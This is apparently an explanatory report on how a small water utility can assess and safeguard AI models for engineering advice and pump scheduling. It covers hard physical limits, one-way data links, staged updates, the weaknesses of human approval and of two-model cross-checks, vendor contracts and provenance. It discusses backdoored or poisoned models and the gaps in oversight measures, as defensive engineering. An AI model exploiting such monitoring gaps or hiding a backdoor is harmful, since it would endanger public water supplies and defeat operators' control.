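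*Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) leaves likelihood out of the first step. This suits AI models because nobody can estimate the chance of a hidden backdoor, but an engineer can say what happens to a pump that runs against a closed valve. The utility also has to decide what it would tolerate. The fictional utility accepts less than a day of downtime but no damage to equipment it needs. Trenchless Technology's *New Perspectives on Cybersecurity* argues that managers should say whether, for example, a two-week boil-water notice is acceptable, so that engineers can design accordingly.

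### Three options for two jobs

Suppose the utility is choosing models for two jobs. One is answering engineers' questions, as the assistant does now. The other is a new job, deciding when to run the pumps that fill the town's water towers so that more pumping happens when electricity is cheap. The candidates are a hosted model from a large developer, a foreign open-weight model that the utility would run on site, and a small model trained on the utility's own records.

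For the first job, the worst outcome might be that an operator working alone at night during a burst main asks the model for a pressure limit, gets one that is too high and enters it. For the second job, the pumps could cycle until their motors fail, or a tower could run dry during a fire. A loss of pressure could also let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the FBI warned of this after attacks on American water systems in summer 2026. With automatic control, nobody would see the bad command before the pump carried it out.

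| | Hosted model | Foreign open-weight model on site | Small model, own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public summary of training data; developer's safety tests; answers to the utility's test questions | File hash; scans and tests of a file that stays the same | The records; a training run that an auditor can repeat; tests on data kept out of training |
| Remaining doubt | Which version is running; most training sources; use of the utility's questions | Hidden backdoors; most training sources; resistance to hijacking | Errors in the records; conditions that the records don't include |
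| Main safeguards | Dated version; a second service ready; no connection to the plant | Machine without internet access; hijacking tests; no connection to the plant | Hard limits; return to the old control rule; staged updates |
| Advising engineers | Yes, if they check limits in the manual | Yes, on the same condition, if staff can run it | No, it can't read manuals |
| Controlling pumps | No | No | Yes, within hard limits, if it beats the old rule |

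Either language model is suitable for advising engineers, as long as it shows the manual page behind each answer and engineers take any limit they enter from that page. A wrong answer then mostly wastes time. The hosted model suits a utility that has no one to maintain its own servers. The on-site model is better if engineers will ask about network diagrams or control logic, because such documents, according to CISA, stay useful to attackers for a long time.

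Neither language model should control the pumps. The hosted one would need a permanent internet connection into the plant, and the pumps would depend on that connection and on a provider that can replace the model. The open-weight model avoids both problems, but no test can rule out a backdoor in it, and scheduling pumps doesn't require a model trained on much of the web. The small model is much easier to check. If it uses only a few inputs, such as tower level, hour and electricity price, the engineers could test every combination.

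The model still has to do better than the utility's current method, which might be a rule that starts a pump when the water tower falls to 60% full and stops it at 90%. CISA advises operators to consider established methods before AI. If the model would save only a few thousand dollars a year in electricity, the utility should probably keep the rule. The utility's records may also not include a large fire, in which case it can only guess how the model would respond to one.

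Before it signs a contract, the utility needs a way to stop using each option. For the hosted model, it could test a second service on the same questions and keep the original manuals organized, since a new assistant may need a new search index. For the open-weight model, it needs a copy of the model file and a spare machine. For the small model, it should get the training code and the right to have someone else retrain the model, in case the provider closes. The old rule should stay in the pump controller so the controller can switch back to it.

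### Limits outside the model's reach

A hard limit is a device or physical property that restricts what equipment can do, regardless of the commands a computer sends. For example, a timer relay can prevent a pump from restarting by keeping its circuit open for a set time after each stop. If that time is ten minutes and a faulty model sends a start command every ten seconds, the pump starts at most six times an hour instead of 360.

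Training slides from the American Public Works Association (APWA) suggest a wired pressure switch downstream of each pump to protect the water main. WaterWorld's *Cybersecurity for small water systems* points out that pipes also set a limit, since an attacker who orders a hundred times the normal dose of lye gets only as much as the pipe can carry. The fictional utility in the INL workbook wants controls that work by physics, have no network connection, and can be checked by staff without a computer.

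These devices must be separate from the controller that receives the model's commands. Mondaq reports that water utilities in at least seven states told the FBI about attacks after 27 July 2026 in which intruders took over internet-exposed controllers and locked staff out. CISA describes related attacks in which intruders disabled the controllers' shutdown and alarm logic. This would have disabled any pressure limit programmed into that logic, but a wired switch would have kept working.

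Hard limits are better at preventing too much of something than too little. A pressure switch can stop a pump, but it can't fill an empty tower. The utility could add a float switch that starts a pump at a low level whatever the model outputs, but engineers would have to decide which device takes priority when the two conflict. No switch helps if the pump model fails to warn about a worn bearing.

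### One-way data and manual operation

A data diode is a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the transmitter is at the plant, the plant can send readings to a model in the office, but nobody can send anything back over that link. This is enough for the pump model, but not for a model that has to send commands to the pumps from outside. The pump scheduler should therefore run on a machine inside the plant, with staff checking each update before carrying it in. A diode doesn't protect the readings after they leave the plant.

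If the scheduler fails, the plant should return to the old level rule before anyone has to drive out to a pump. The utility can set the conditions for this switch in advance, such as the model producing no output for five minutes or a tower's water level falling below 40%. The controller has to apply these conditions independently of the model.

Manual operation is the last fallback, and it requires staff. In INL's example, some stations are one to two hours away by road, and the utility has a contract that would let it staff manual operation for up to two weeks before it needed emergency money. Wright and Lampe recommend regular practice in reduced modes of operation, including one in which staff don't know whether their data is valid. Staff would face the same uncertainty if they suspected someone had poisoned a model. They could practise by comparing the gauges at the pumps with the readings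 on the screen, and running the station from the gauges when the two disagree.

### When a person has to approve

The utility could require an engineer to approve each of the scheduler's commands. Suppose the scheduler proposes 200 commands a day and one in 10,000 would do harm. The engineer would see a harmful command about once every 50 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. By then, many people would be approving commands without reading them.

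The person approving a proposal may also have no independent information. If a sensor is stuck, the engineer and the model receive the same wrong tower level, so the engineer will find the model's proposal reasonable. CISA warns that people who depend on AI can miss safety information that the AI failed to detect, and that a fault in an AI system with direct control can escalate before operators notice. Staff can lose the manual skills they need to judge a proposal or take over.

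Approval works better for a few important decisions, such as taking a pumping station out of service. The engineer should have to check something the model didn't produce, such as a gauge or the page in the manual. The utility can measure how well this works by adding harmless but wrong proposals during training and counting how many the staff reject. For routine pump starts, the timer relay is a better safeguard than an engineer who has already approved 50 commands that day.

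### Fixed versions and staged updates

Pinning a version means continuing to use exactly the model that passed the tests, by checking a file's hash or requesting a dated version of a hosted service. Lampe and Wright's questions for vendors include whether the equipment's owner can accept or reject a patch. Without that control, a utility can't really pin a version.

When an update arrives, the utility can first run the new model alongside the old one without acting on the new model's output. It can then let the new version control one pump whose failure would do little harm, and let it control the others if nothing goes wrong. The old version should stay on the machine so that staff can switch back within minutes.

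Running the new model alongside the old one for a month, at one decision an hour, gives 720 decisions. If none is bad, the utility can be 95% confident that the new model's failure rate is below about 0.4% under similar conditions, which still allows about three bad decisions a month. Staging therefore catches common faults but misses rare ones, including any backdoor. It also delays security fixes, so the utility should update the surrounding software separately where the provider allows it.

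### Can two models check each other?

The utility might run two models and act only when they agree. If each fails on 1% of decisions and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

At one decision an hour, that is slightly less than once a year. But the models may share a faulty sensor or the same training data. Reliability engineers often handle this with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that affects all of them. If p is the failure rate of each model, the probability that both fail is

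βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.001 and coincidence contributes 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, 11 times as high as before, or nine or ten joint failures a year. A third model would hardly help, because the shared cause would still make all three fail 0.001 of the time.

A β of 10% is not pessimistic for industrial equipment. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests values from 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in a standard handbook. At 20%, the two models would fail together with probability 0.0021. These β values come from valves and detectors, so they are only a rough guide to AI. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill,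 Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted the beta factor method to software in digital control systems by looking at what redundant programs have in common.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. A check that compares two models' answers would therefore miss many of the errors they make together. These percentages aren't values of β, because they don't measure how often both models fail.

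*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer on those problems. A calculation from how often pairs of models fail together predicted only 2.3%, so measuring pairs can understate the risk for a larger group. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

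Studies in other subjects found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all three models in a group often gave the same wrong answer to a medical question, including high-risk ones.

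Combining models can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, the gain was less than half of what it would have been if the models had failed independently. The paper recommends measuring how correlated the models' errors are, rather than inferring it from the vendors' names, and repeating the measurement after every update. This would be hard for a utility whose models are fairly accurate. If each model is wrong 1% of the time, 500 test questions will produce about five errors per model, too few to show how much the errors overlap.

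If two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and an engineer should look into it. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, especially if both models derive from the same base model, which a lineage test might reveal. The manual or a hydraulic calculation is a better check on a pressure limit than a second model, since neither depends on the web text that both models may have been trained on.

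### What a contract can add

After a bad output, the utility will want to know what happened and who pays. Lawyers at the firm Foley, writing on Mondaq, describe a factory whose AI inspection tool starts to miss defects after an update. The cause could be ordinary drift, corrupted training data, a tampered model or an undisclosed outside service. Without a record of the components and their changes, the factory can't tell which. The lawyers recommend contract terms that require a list of components, notice of important changes before they reach production, audit rights and preservation of evidence. They also want the provider to obtain the same information from its own suppliers. If the provider won't disclose some information, an outside reviewer could examine it or a third party could hold it in escrow.

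Standard contracts offer much less. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. In the sample, 88% of AI vendors cap their liability. Only 17% promise that the product will work as its documentation describes, compared with 42% for online software in general. About 92% claim wider rights to customers' data than the service needs, which matters to a utility that sends out its pump readings. Minnesota Lawyer's *AI vendor contracts shift risk to businesses, lawyers warn* (2025) adds that vendors commonly describe answers as for information only and accept no responsibility for their accuracy.

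A small utility will get different terms from different providers. The table gives a rough idea of what it could realistically expect.

| Term | From the large developer | From the pump model's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of updates | General notice when a version retires | Notice before each update, and a right to refuse it |
| Audit | Certificates and published reports | An independent auditor's check of the training records |
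| Evidence after an incident | Mostly what the utility has logged itself | Old model versions, logs and training data, kept for an agreed period |
| Liability | A standard cap, perhaps higher on a dearer plan | A negotiable cap, worth only what the provider or its insurer can pay |

IAPP's *Contracting around AI* confirms that some vendors offer higher liability caps to customers on enterprise plans. A utility without its own technology lawyer could start from the list of buyer-friendly provisions in Business Law Today (2024), which covers data ownership, security, warranties and liability. If the utility can negotiate only one or two terms, requiring the provider to give notice of updates and preserve evidence is probably more useful than raising the cap. For example, if a provider caps its liability at a yearly fee of $20,000 and a ruined pump costs $300,000, doubling the cap still leaves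 the utility with most of the loss.

### Sharing the work of assessment

Few small utilities could do all this alone. They typically have one to three technical employees, who also have other jobs, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). If 200 utilities considering the same model each paid $1,000, they could spend $200,000 on specialists to scan the model, test it for hijacking and question its provider.

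Water utilities can already get some shared help. The American Water Works Association offers a tool that produces a prioritised list of security measures for a particular utility. In Texas, the Project Watershed 250 programme, which started in August 2026, gives participating water utilities free assessments and help with repairs. MeriTalk describes these as general security services, so a utility would have to ask whether they cover AI models.

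A shared assessment can evaluate the provider and the model, but it can't determine the worst outcome at each utility. That depends on details only local engineers know, such as which tower supplies the hospital or which relay is broken. Sharing also means that if the specialists miss a backdoor, all 200 utilities may install it. Publishing the test methods would let others look for gaps in them, but it would also help attackers.

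### If the harm is contained, does the origin matter?

Some engineers would say that an operator with good hard limits can ignore where a model came from. Signatures and scanners can both miss a backdoor, but a relay limits the damage whether it comes from a backdoor or an ordinary error. INL's assumption that attackers will get in supports this view. A utility with $10,000 to spend on the pump scheduler should buy relays before paying to investigate the model's history.

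But containment prevents only the harms that engineers anticipated and could block. A relay can't stop an engineer from believing a false answer, or make the pump model report a failure it has missed. A model can also do damage within its limits. If the timer allows six starts an hour, a scheduler that uses all six every hour could wear out the motors in a few years, and the repair bills would look like ordinary maintenance costs.

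Limits at each plant also do little about failures that hit many plants at once. Mondaq describes an attack on more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota over two days in July 2026. One treatment plant went offline for a few hours. If a backdoor in a widely used model forced that many utilities into manual operation at the same time, they might all call the same contractors, and two-week plans that looked sound individually could fail. Records of which utilities use each model, and what that model derives from, would show whom to warn.

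Provenance also helps after a failure that the limits contained. If the relay stops a pump from cycling, the utility still has to decide whether to restart the model, go back to an earlier version or replace the provider. It can't choose sensibly without knowing what changed. INL itself includes supplier checks among its twelve principles, and Wright and Lampe say these may need to go further than a company's usual checks because they start from the worst outcomes.

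How much the utility should spend on provenance therefore depends on the risks its safeguards don't cover. Once the relays and the old rule are in place, the pump scheduler poses fairly little remaining risk, so a hash, the training records and a history of updates would probably be enough. Nothing similar stops a wrong answer from the assistant before it reaches an engineer, so the utility should ask more about where the assistant's engineering texts came from, even though the assistant is further from the machinery.
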